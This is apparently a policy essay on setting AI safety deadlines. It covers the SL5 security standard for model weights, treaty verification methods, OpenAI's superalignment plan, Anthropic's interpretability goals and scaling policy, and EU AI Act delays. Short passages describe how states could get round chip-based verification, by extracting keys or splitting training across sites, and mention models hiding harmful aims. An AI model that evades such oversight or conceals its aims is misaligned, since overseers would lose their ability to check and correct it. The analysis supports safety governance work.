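*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules with later assessments. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. But for the environmental and workplace safety rules, estimates of the cost per unit, such as each tonne of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often lower than predicted because the rules had achieved less than expected, so a total below the forecast doesn't prove that industry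 found a cheaper method.

Ruckelshaus accepted an estimate that the exhaust controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model. A later study for CARB found that new controls added significant costs in 1975 and from 1979 to 1981, but that carmakers did not fully pass these costs on in their prices and that total sales barely suffered. This contradicts Iacocca's prediction, but it doesn't show that the controls were cheap, because shareholders or suppliers may have absorbed part of the cost.

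California's regulators made the opposite mistake and underestimated what electric cars would cost. By 1995, forecasts of the rule's cost differed so much that they were of little use. One consultancy told CARB that the rule would cost California $20 billion by 2010. Another estimated anything from a saving of $2,000 to a cost of around $10,000 per tonne of pollution avoided.

Governments also should not assume that a slower timetable always saves money, because companies may spend the extra time investing in equipment that they will soon have to replace. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* that phasing out hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, would cost less if countries did it faster than the treaty requires. Nobody can yet compare this prediction with the result.

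### How far the cases apply to AI

Researchers often describe technology-forcing rules as successful, but they base that judgement on a small number of famous laws. Few people study the rules that regulators quietly dropped, so technology forcing may look more successful than it is. Regulators also tend to force technology when they have already seen a promising prototype. Success can also mean different things. Lee and colleagues measured innovation by counting patents, but companies can file many patents in response to a law and still miss its deadline.

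All of these laws required companies to improve or replace a product that already worked. None required anyone to solve a basic scientific problem, and each had a largely accepted test, such as grams of pollutant per mile. Some AI safeguards are similar. Companies already know how to encrypt files and restrict access to computers, so a law could reasonably require much stronger protection for AI models within a few years. But nobody has a reliable way to prove that an advanced model isn't hiding harmful aims. A law could set a deadline for developing one, but regulators could not be sure that it was possible, or even agree on how to recognise it.

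The harm from a mistake may also differ between cars and AI. The court in 1973 compared a year of slightly dirtier air with the risk of closing car factories, and reasonably preferred to delay the standard. If an AI safeguard protects against a much larger disaster, going a year without it could be far worse than interrupting a company's sales. A government would then have reason to delay the product until the safeguard is ready. Ruckelshaus could not hold back cars this way because he had to let the industry meet basic demand, but a government may be able to hold back a new AI model that nobody yet depends on.

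## AI security and verification targets built from lists of steps

Holding back an AI model helps only if someone is building safeguards in the meantime, and some take years to build. Planners have set targets for protecting AI models from theft and for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty by listing the necessary steps and asking which must start early. These plans are too recent to have succeeded or failed, so they are better evidence of what such lists are useful for than of how often people complete them.

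### Five levels of protection

A model's weights are the numbers a company obtains by training it. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying for the training, and can remove its safety restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. It then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop.

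| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | The routine operations of leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

These levels give a target its criterion but not its date, because they describe what would stop an attacker, not when one will try. Leading AI companies are far from SL5. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The companies don't publish this information, so her estimate rests on her dealings with them.

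### A standard that starts with the slowest work

Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre firms take part in its technical work. In the group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want SL5 to be achievable by 2028/2029, and want any leading AI company to be able to switch it on within six months of choosing to.

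Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Stopping such an attacker takes hundreds of measures, many of which already appear in government security rules. The group left most of those for later versions and began with facilities, hardware and organisational capability, because a company can't add these at short notice.

Computers, for example, give off faint radio signals that a spy can read from outside the building. The remedy is a windowless room with shielding in its walls, floor and ceiling, which is much easier to include in a new building than to add to an old one. The organisational work is also slow, because only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The company has to find, vet and train enough of these people before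 it can open the rooms.

The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", groups of computers with no internet connection and a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the outgoing link carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying all of them would take about 231 days, even if nobody noticed the theft. The limit works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than its weights. It does little to protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a person could pass on some of these in a brief conversation.

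Thiergart and colleagues accept that the limit may make it infeasible to train a single model across several distant data centres, which some companies may want to do. Such training requires constantly sending large amounts of data between the centres, and under the draft standard companies would have to carry that data on encrypted disks. A company that had come to depend on such training might be unable to switch on SL5 in six months without stopping its main project.

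### One requirement, traced back to the first step

Accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, show how a distant goal requires work to start now. The steps below start from the end state and work backwards.

1. An attacker who controls the surrounding computer, taps the cables between chips or opens up a chip still can't read the weights.
2. To make that possible, each chip must control access to its own memory, decrypt data only internally and refuse unapproved code. It must also prove its identity with a key that the manufacturer embedded in it.
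3. The AI company must buy chips that can do this and test a sample before accepting them.
4. The chipmaker must build the features in before "tapeout", when the finished design goes to the factory.
5. The chipmaker must agree to the features earlier still, while it is deciding on the chip's basic architecture.
6. The AI company must therefore take its requirements to chipmakers at the start of a new design and write them into its purchase contracts.

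The last step on the list is the first one to take, and it requires only some meetings and a contract. A company thinking about this year's attacks would have little reason to hold those meetings, so backcasting helped identify a useful step. The backcast also shows how much work remains. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checks still depend on the computer's main processor, and chipmakers don't generally claim that their security features withstand physical attack.

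The list gives much weaker support for the date. Thiergart and colleagues write only that such features take "years to develop". Suppose, as a guess, that getting from the first meeting to delivered chips takes three years, and testing and installing them takes another six months. A company that began in March 2026 would finish in September 2029, within the 2028/2029 window with only three months to spare. If the chips took four years, it would miss the window. An appendix to the standard lists the availability of suitable chips "in time for deployment" as an open question, so the drafters don't know whether the chips, which may be the slowest step, will be ready by the date.

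A company could reduce its need for help from chipmakers by restricting its existing chips to programs that engineers had checked in advance, individually and in combination, for any way of leaking data. Its own engineers would have a harder job, though, and nobody yet knows whether the method would suit ordinary training and research.

### What the drafters have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues single out three other uncertainties. The first is whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, or need the government's help or new legal powers. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The third is whether long-distance links between secure sites can be safe from a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link.

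These problems threaten the date in different ways. Money and testing could probably settle the question about network links, and if the answer is bad, companies can use disks instead. Vetting may depend on a legislature or an intelligence agency, neither of which has promised to act. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign citizens in important jobs. Detecting malicious data is harder to plan for because it needs a research breakthrough, and nobody can predict how long one will take. Under the draft, companies should isolate and screen outside data in the meantime, and pay for research.

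It is also unclear who would decide that a company had reached SL5. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and an appendix raises the question of whether that means much compared with government approval. A company can more easily meet a target on time if it can declare the target met itself, but outsiders then have less reason to believe the claim.

### The forecast behind the date

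The task force's date comes from a forecast as well as from the list of steps. The task force intends SL5 mainly to protect a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. At that point the company's models could be improving very quickly, so a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the think tank that hosts the group, says it "seems likely" that, on the default path, SL5 will come after automated AI research.

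That compares an arrival date with a readiness date, but "likely" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. The standard cites OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that AI might build its own successors within one or two years. Both companies are trying to build such systems, so these statements are partly plans.

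OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) now gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. If SL5 became available on the first day of 2028 and OpenAI activated it immediately, the protections could take until July to take effect, about four months too late. If it became available at the end of 2028, they could be 15 months late. OpenAI may well miss its own date, and its first automated researcher may not be worth a top-priority attack. But a planner who accepted both dates would have to look for a quicker safeguard or ask OpenAI to wait.

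The task force's stated aims have also varied. The Institute for Security and Technology's staff profile of Lisa Thiergart gives a much shorter activation time than the standard, while the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile describes companies that are already protected.

| Statement | What should exist | By when | Time to switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, talk, May 2025 | The option of SL5 for US companies | Within three years | Not given |
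| Institute for Security and Technology, task force page, undated | The option of SL5 for US companies | "In the coming years" | 3–6 months |
| Institute for Security and Technology, staff profile, undated | The option of SL5 for US companies | Not given | 1–3 months |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The option of SL5 for leading AI companies | 2028/2029 | 6 months |
| Foresight Institute, profile, 2026 | Companies actually protected against state attacks | 2028 | Not given |

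Three years from the talk is May 2028, so the standard's "2028/2029" could mean no delay or one of up to 19 months. The other differences matter more. A company that needs one month to switch on its protections can wait for much clearer evidence of danger than one that needs six. Every company could also have the option of SL5 in 2028 without any of them being protected by it.

Thiergart also said in the talk that the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years, or by May 2027 at the latest, and was probably already about three years late. Since then the task force has produced its draft, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's organisation is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* lists plans that include a new version of the standard, guidance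 on applying it, and work with the US standards agency. This is real progress on design, but companies can't store their model weights in mock data centres.

### Keeping an option open as a target

The task force calls its aim "optionality". Such a target is met when people could put a safeguard in place within a stated time, whether or not they ever do. The 100 Days Mission similarly pairs years of preparation with a quick response.

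Suppose, as an invented example, that preparing for SL5 costs a company $2 billion and running it costs another $5 billion, mostly because it slows research. Doing both now costs $7 billion. If there is a 40 percent chance that the company will ever need SL5, preparing now and running it only if needed costs $4 billion on average (2 + 0.4 × 5). Companies that disagree about when the danger will arrive, or whether it will, might all be willing to pay the first $2 billion.

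The $3 billion saving comes with the risk of deciding too late. If switching on takes six months, a company that waits until its model is worth stealing will be exposed for six months. To avoid that, it has to act on a forecast, just when slowing its research would hurt it most. An option target makes that decision possible but postpones it, which is probably one reason companies find such a target easier to accept.

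An option is also hard to check. Anyone can see whether a secure data centre is running, but the best test of whether a company could switch to one within six months is to make it try. The company can also lose the ability to switch as vetted employees leave and new chips replace the ones that engineers tested. A government that pays for an option should therefore also pay for regular drills.

Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, wants the US government to buy this option. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he argues that companies will spend too little on security on their own, because they compete with one another and would bear only part of the harm from a theft. He proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, led from the White House, that covers software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as government teams that attack the systems to test them.

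The plan for buildings has the clearest sequence:

- Government agencies study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert existing sites.
- They build small pilot facilities that can run finished models but not train large new ones.
- They join with companies to build full-scale centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The pilots are a sensible hedge. They would let engineers find design faults cheaply, and in an emergency they could house a model found after training to be dangerous. The country would then have some protection well before the full centres were ready.

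Nevo also names an agency for most of the tasks, which the task force's draft doesn't do. But naming an agency doesn't commit it, as the 100 Days Mission showed. Two to three years looks short for a programme that goes from a feasibility study to full-scale construction, but is more believable for developing the tools and testing them in a pilot.

### Checking that countries keep an AI agreement

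Preventing theft also matters for treaties, because limiting who may develop a dangerous model achieves little if others can steal it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes protecting model weights among the work that must begin early. Thiergart also co-wrote the SL5 standard, and Nevo worked on both the RAND report and the sprint proposal. Because of this overlap, the documents' agreement that preparation is urgent is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

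Verification means checking that the other side is following the rules. Scher and Thiergart considered how countries could find out where AI chips are, whether anyone is using known chips for a forbidden training run, and whether the model that inspectors test is the one a developer really uses. They concluded that the "vast majority" of the methods they examined need years of research and development first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews. They expect a determined state could get round the technical methods until engineers have made much more progress.

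| Method | How ready it is | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centres and count chips | Possible now, according to Scher and Thiergart | Governments let the inspectors in |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Little preparation needed, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they work | Governments set up the schemes |
| Slow links between groups of chips, so that the groups can't train a large model together | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology, according to Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors get physical access |
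| Devices attached to chips that check their data traffic or power use | A state could get round them at present, according to Baker and colleagues | Engineers design, make and test the devices |
| Security features inside chips | A state could get round them at present, according to Baker and colleagues | Engineers develop designs that all sides trust, and leading chipmakers adopt them |

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a message from a server at a known location. No signal travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can have a different chip answer in its place. The method therefore needs chips that resist tampering.

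Counting computing time is also less reliable if a training run can be spread across many data centres. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. The remaining 72,000 chip-hours are far too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. But 100 such centres would have 7.2 million unexplained chip-hours in total, enough for three runs if they could work together. Scher and Thiergart warn that training spread across many sites may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres. As this kind of training improves, a method that would work today could fail before a treaty is signed.

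Baker and colleagues list the outstanding work for each technical method, and most of it has a natural order. Engineers have to develop the designs and try them in pilot projects, for which AI companies could volunteer. "Red teams", experts who act as a cheating state, then try to defeat the designs. It makes sense to manufacture the devices in large numbers or ask chipmakers to adopt the designs only after this testing. Engineers have to return to the design stage each time a red team succeeds, so a planner who allows for only one round of testing will probably set too early a date.

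The lists give less complete information about lead times than about tasks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also think it would take a few years to make current AI models reliably refuse to help break an agreement. The summary by Baker and colleagues gives no durations for its tasks, so a government could use it to decide what to fund this year, but not to promise that verification will work by 2030.

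The lead time also depends on what governments will tolerate. Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. Two governments that let each other's inspectors into their data centres could start checking soon, while governments that insist on secrecy would have to wait for devices that can confirm compliance without revealing anything else. The same treaty might therefore be verifiable within a year or only after ten. Both studies set aside the question of what governments will tolerate, since Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support and Baker and colleagues concentrate on how verification could work.

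Political support may also appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival states cooperated quickly. If an AI disaster had the same effect, governments would have to use whatever verification methods were ready. This is a good reason to develop them before anyone agrees to a treaty, and it makes verification another option target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly urges the United States to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities and to prepare for international agreements.

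Security has progressed more than the rest of the list. The SL5 draft and the mock data centres address the theft of weights. In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for tools to pace AI development, which suggests that some people who would work under such controls want them. Their support may help with funding and pilot projects, but it doesn't make any device harder to cheat.

SL5 and verification inside chips need many of the same features, including tamper protection and a way for a chip to prove what software it is running. A leading chipmaker could therefore advance both plans by agreeing to provide these features, or delay both by refusing. Verification requires more than SL5 because China and the United States would each have to trust chips that the other might have had a chance to alter, while an AI company pursuing SL5 only has to trust its own supplier. Baker and colleagues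 therefore want open designs that many experts can examine, and note that countries may have to replace existing chips.

### A workshop that worked backwards from 2045

Engineers can list the parts of a secure chip, but listing the steps towards a good society is much harder. RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to current problems, tried to list such steps at a one-day workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024 (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*). The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress.

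The organisers supplied two descriptions of a happy 2045. In one, AI collected everyone's opinions so that billions of people could take part in decisions. In the other, people with technological enhancements lived peacefully alongside people without them. Two groups each took one scenario and imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how it came about. The organisers asked for the key actions of 2025 to 2030, the later events, and any surprises. A journalist then interviewed a member of each group as if they were the book's author.

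Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, on machines that replaced workers, on investment booms and crashes, and on monopolies. The groups then revised their stories.

In the morning, participants mostly criticised the scenarios. One group doubted its scenario's assumption that AI would make the world economy 20 times larger. After the history session, the discussions broadened. The same group considered how twentieth-century institutions might have to change, and the other concentrated on regulation and investment. By the end of the day, participants had discussed new approaches to monopolies, more technical expertise in government, and international cooperation on rules.

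Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they didn't formally evaluate its effect. In the afternoon, each group was also attempting the same task for the second time, so people might have moved on from criticising the scenario anyway. Participants couldn't always settle arguments with history. Some thought regulation had killed innovation on the railways, while others blamed trade unions.

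The choice of participants and scenarios also limits the results. Most participants were connected with RAND or the Long Run Institute, and none had chosen the future they were working towards, which may be why they spent the morning criticising it. The organisers also deliberately left out catastrophic risks, so the workshop is of little help to a government that wants a safeguard against them.

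The workshop produced a less usable list than the SL5 or verification studies did. Although the organisers asked about 2025 to 2030, the policy ideas in the proceedings have no deadlines, and nobody is responsible for carrying them out. An idea such as more flexible regulation would need several more rounds of work before anyone could estimate its lead time. The European water workshops also struggled to assign work, but they lasted longer and produced dates.

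Lempert and colleagues suggest letting participants write their own scenarios, surveying them before and after, and comparing groups that hear the historical cases with groups that don't. Such a trial could show whether history helps people think of more options. To find out whether it helps them set better targets, the organisers would also have to check some years later which of the proposed actions anyone had taken.

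## AI safety deadlines and capability triggers

AI companies and lawmakers have made firmer public commitments than the workshop did, and enough time has passed to check several of them. Some set a date, while others require a company to have a safeguard in place after a specified event, usually a test result.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained the deadline with a forecast that such systems could arrive within the decade. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said they had wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI progressed very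 fast, but he did not add up the time each step would take.

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it with large amounts of computing power. To train it on work that people can't easily check, the team would use other AI systems to help check that work. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

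OpenAI published no dated steps and said it would share more of its roadmap later. When the interviewer asked where the team should be after two years, Leike worked back from the deadline:

- By mid-2025, the team would know which techniques could align the automated researcher, and most of the remaining work would be engineering.
- By mid-2026, it would have mostly finished the automated researcher.
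- By mid-2027, it would have used the automated researcher to solve the main problem.

This backcast allows two years for research only because that is what the deadline leaves. Leike expected the dates to move with AI progress. If models were still too weak to help in 2027, the project would run late, but superintelligence would be further away too. This reasoning holds only if AI becomes useful for alignment research well before it becomes dangerous. A model that can automate alignment research can probably automate other AI research as well, so the team might have had very little time to use it before AI became dangerous.

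OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it was solved. This is better than letting the company decide, but OpenAI named no test and no organisation that could declare success. Leike said an audit had to be independent of OpenAI. He worried about a case where most experts thought a model was safe, a few did not, and each week of delay cost the company a fortune. OpenAI's standard doesn't settle what should happen in that case.

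The plan failed first on resources. OpenAI had promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from about six anonymous sources that the team never received anything close to this and that leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most of it in the last year. Because the pledge was based on the computing power secured by July 2023, it would also become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold by 2027, the whole pledge would have equalled 2 percent of it.

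Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after ten months. The first of Leike's interim dates was still a year away, so we can learn little from the case about whether four years was enough. But OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and if it had published the team's share each quarter, outsiders could have seen the shortfall long before any research was due.

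*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a 2023 commentary, raised a different concern, praising the resources but doubting that the plan made the hard parts of alignment any easier. OpenAI's current target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, eight months after the old alignment deadline, so the safety work would have finished first if both plans had held.

### Anthropic's interpretability goal

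Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei announced Anthropic's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for a "brain scan" that would probably reveal faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power.

In the essay, Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable interpretability scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before the scan. The goal's date matches his forecast of when that danger could arrive. The goal may be compatible with the later date for a full scan, since detecting most problems could be easier, but he didn't explain the difference.

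He proposed ways to narrow the gap. More researchers could speed up interpretability research, and limits on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for that research before building the most powerful systems. If such systems would otherwise arrive in 2027, a two-year delay would move them to 2029, still before the earliest date he forecast for the scan.

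The technical gap was large too. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3 percent at most. They had also begun to trace how features combine. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

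The essay gives no dated steps towards the goal and doesn't say who would judge whether it has been met. "Most" is hard to check because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic had tried one promising kind of test, in which one group hid a flaw in a model and others searched for it. Several groups found it, some with interpretability tools. If researchers hid one flaw in each of 50 models and found 40 of the flaws, they could claim to detect 80 percent of deliberately hidden flaws, but these may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training.

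Anthropic also backed the goal with money, joining a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, according to VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*. Some researchers doubt the approach. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though its writer once believed it was. If this argument is right, more funding would not make the deadline achievable.

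Anthropic later set a smaller goal with a clearer date. By 1 October 2026, its assessments of new models would use interpretability in a way that revealed more than observing the models' behaviour did. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records "moderate confidence" in this part of a broader alignment goal, all of which the company retired on 19 October. The company said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent reports on new models included interpretability evidence. It also admitted testing its safety arguments less thoroughly than it had intended.

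Researchers are using interpretability on new models, but this doesn't show that it can detect most problems. Anthropic's current goals include no dated target for interpretability. The company retired the smaller goal less than three months before the deadline, if "by 2027" means before the year begins.

### The EU's fixed dates

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, set legal deadlines. Most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later.

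The Act describes the duties in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose. Technical standards were supposed to specify what the duties mean in practice. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by 30 April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to apply them. It made the request in May 2023, before the EU had agreed on the final text of the law. That left just under two years for a process that commonly takes about three, so anyone forecasting from past standards would have expected a delay.

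The standards were the step that fell behind schedule. By spring 2025 the standards bodies expected to keep working into 2026, so officials knew of the problem more than a year before the duties were due. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, from 2 August 2028.

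Companies that asked for a delay argued that they could not sensibly redesign a product before knowing what the standards would require. Smaller firms would have suffered most, since they can't easily pay lawyers to interpret a general law. Campaign groups replied that the duties were in the law itself, that standards were only one way to comply, and that a delay would leave people unprotected for longer. Under the Act, most systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their makers change them significantly, so a later date exempts more systems.

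Some delay was probably justified once the standards were late, but EU lawmakers could have limited the damage by acting sooner. They could also have postponed only the duties that depended on missing standards, as governments did with difficult uses of CFCs. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for work that their rivals could put off.

The Commission first proposed something closer to a trigger. The duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with the two new dates as a final limit. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around. A trigger would have guaranteed companies time to read the standards, but slow drafting of the standards would have automatically delayed the law, up to the limit.

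### What a trigger avoids and what it still needs

In AI safety policies, the trigger is usually a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) describes its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies and found that they generally called for testing models during training, before release and after release.

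A capability trigger doesn't require anyone to predict when the capability will arrive, so people whose forecasts differ by decades can accept the same rule. But a trigger doesn't make the safeguard quicker to build. If the work takes two years and begins when a model fails the test, the company must either withhold the model for two years or use it without the safeguard.

Adaptive planning is a standard method for dealing with slow changes such as rising seas. Planners choose measurements to watch, called signposts, and decide in advance which values should start which actions. Suppose a flood barrier will protect a town until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and a new one takes 15 years to build. If the sea rises one centimetre a year, work must start when the rise reaches 45 centimetres; at two centimetres a year, it must start at 30. The town needs to know how long construction takes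 and how much the sea is likely to rise over the next 15 years, but not the sea level in 2100.

Anthropic's first policy had a margin of this kind. Its tests were supposed to leave a "6x scaling buffer", so that a model could grow sixfold in scale before reaching the danger level. The size of a sufficient margin depends on the lead time. If scale grows by a factor of *g* each year and the safeguard takes *L* years,

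margin needed = *g*^*L*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a ninefold yearly increase in effective scale, which combines computing power with better methods, as an illustration. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, and a safeguard that takes two years to develop needs an 81-fold margin. If AI research sped up so that two years of progress took one, the sixfold margin would last about five months, and the same safeguard would need a margin of more than 6,500-fold.

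These figures assume that danger rises predictably with scale, which Anthropic could not establish. In October 2024, the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to measure the safety margin and that it could not predict the margin confidently with its methods. It had relied on rough predictions instead. A trigger with a safety margin still depends on a forecast, though usually a shorter-range and easier one than predicting when a capability will arrive.

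The approach worked best where Anthropic began early. It published plans for its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, in October 2024, when its teams were already building them. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Because of this early work, Anthropic only had to switch them on in response to the test result, which it did in May 2025. The company had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, and nobody can estimate how long an unspecified safeguard will take to build. Keeping a safeguard ready to activate, as the SL5 planners propose, would have required specifying it first.

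### When the test result is unclear

A capability trigger needs a test with a clear result, and Anthropic found that its own tests were often inconclusive. By February 2026 its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the result was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

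The lead time therefore includes the time the study takes. Suppose a laboratory trial takes nine months, a safeguard takes a year to build, and a company releases a better model every three months. If the company waits for the trial to finish before starting work on the safeguard, it will have the safeguard 21 months after the trial began, by which time it will have released seven more models.

Anthropic dealt with the doubt by applying the stronger safeguards as a precaution. This protected its own users, but the company had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, and it couldn't tell governments that one definitely had. A similar problem arose with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

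The company that runs the test usually also sets the threshold. Anthropic has revised its thresholds several times, often for sensible reasons such as removing an ambiguity. But it faces the temptation Gerard and Lave identified in the airbag case, where the agency responsible for a deadline could postpone it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The new version dropped that general pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it commits Anthropic to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months.

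Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests were ambiguous, governments had become less interested in AI safety rules, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise that if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

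The argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause by one company may only change which company reaches the danger first. But the remaining promise depends on Anthropic's own uncertain measurements of its model's capability and its lead over competitors. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

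The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models were left. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. This seems a fair description of most releases. The policy does require outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, but the reviewers can only publish their criticism and can't stop a release.

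### Seven months of dated goals

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals instead of firm commitments. It calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on them. Its updates up to 19 October 2026 are an unusually complete record for an AI company.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Done |
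| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Done on 29 March, but no new goal followed |
| List what extreme security would need, with early estimates of cost and time | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Done |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution, its published principles for the model | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with some parts done |
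| Automated search for ways round its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Done on 6 October 2026 |
| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Still open |

The automated search is the best example of a checkable goal. Anthropic said in advance that the system must do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. It compared them on eight questions across three generations of its software, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic designed and judged the test, but others could run a similar one.

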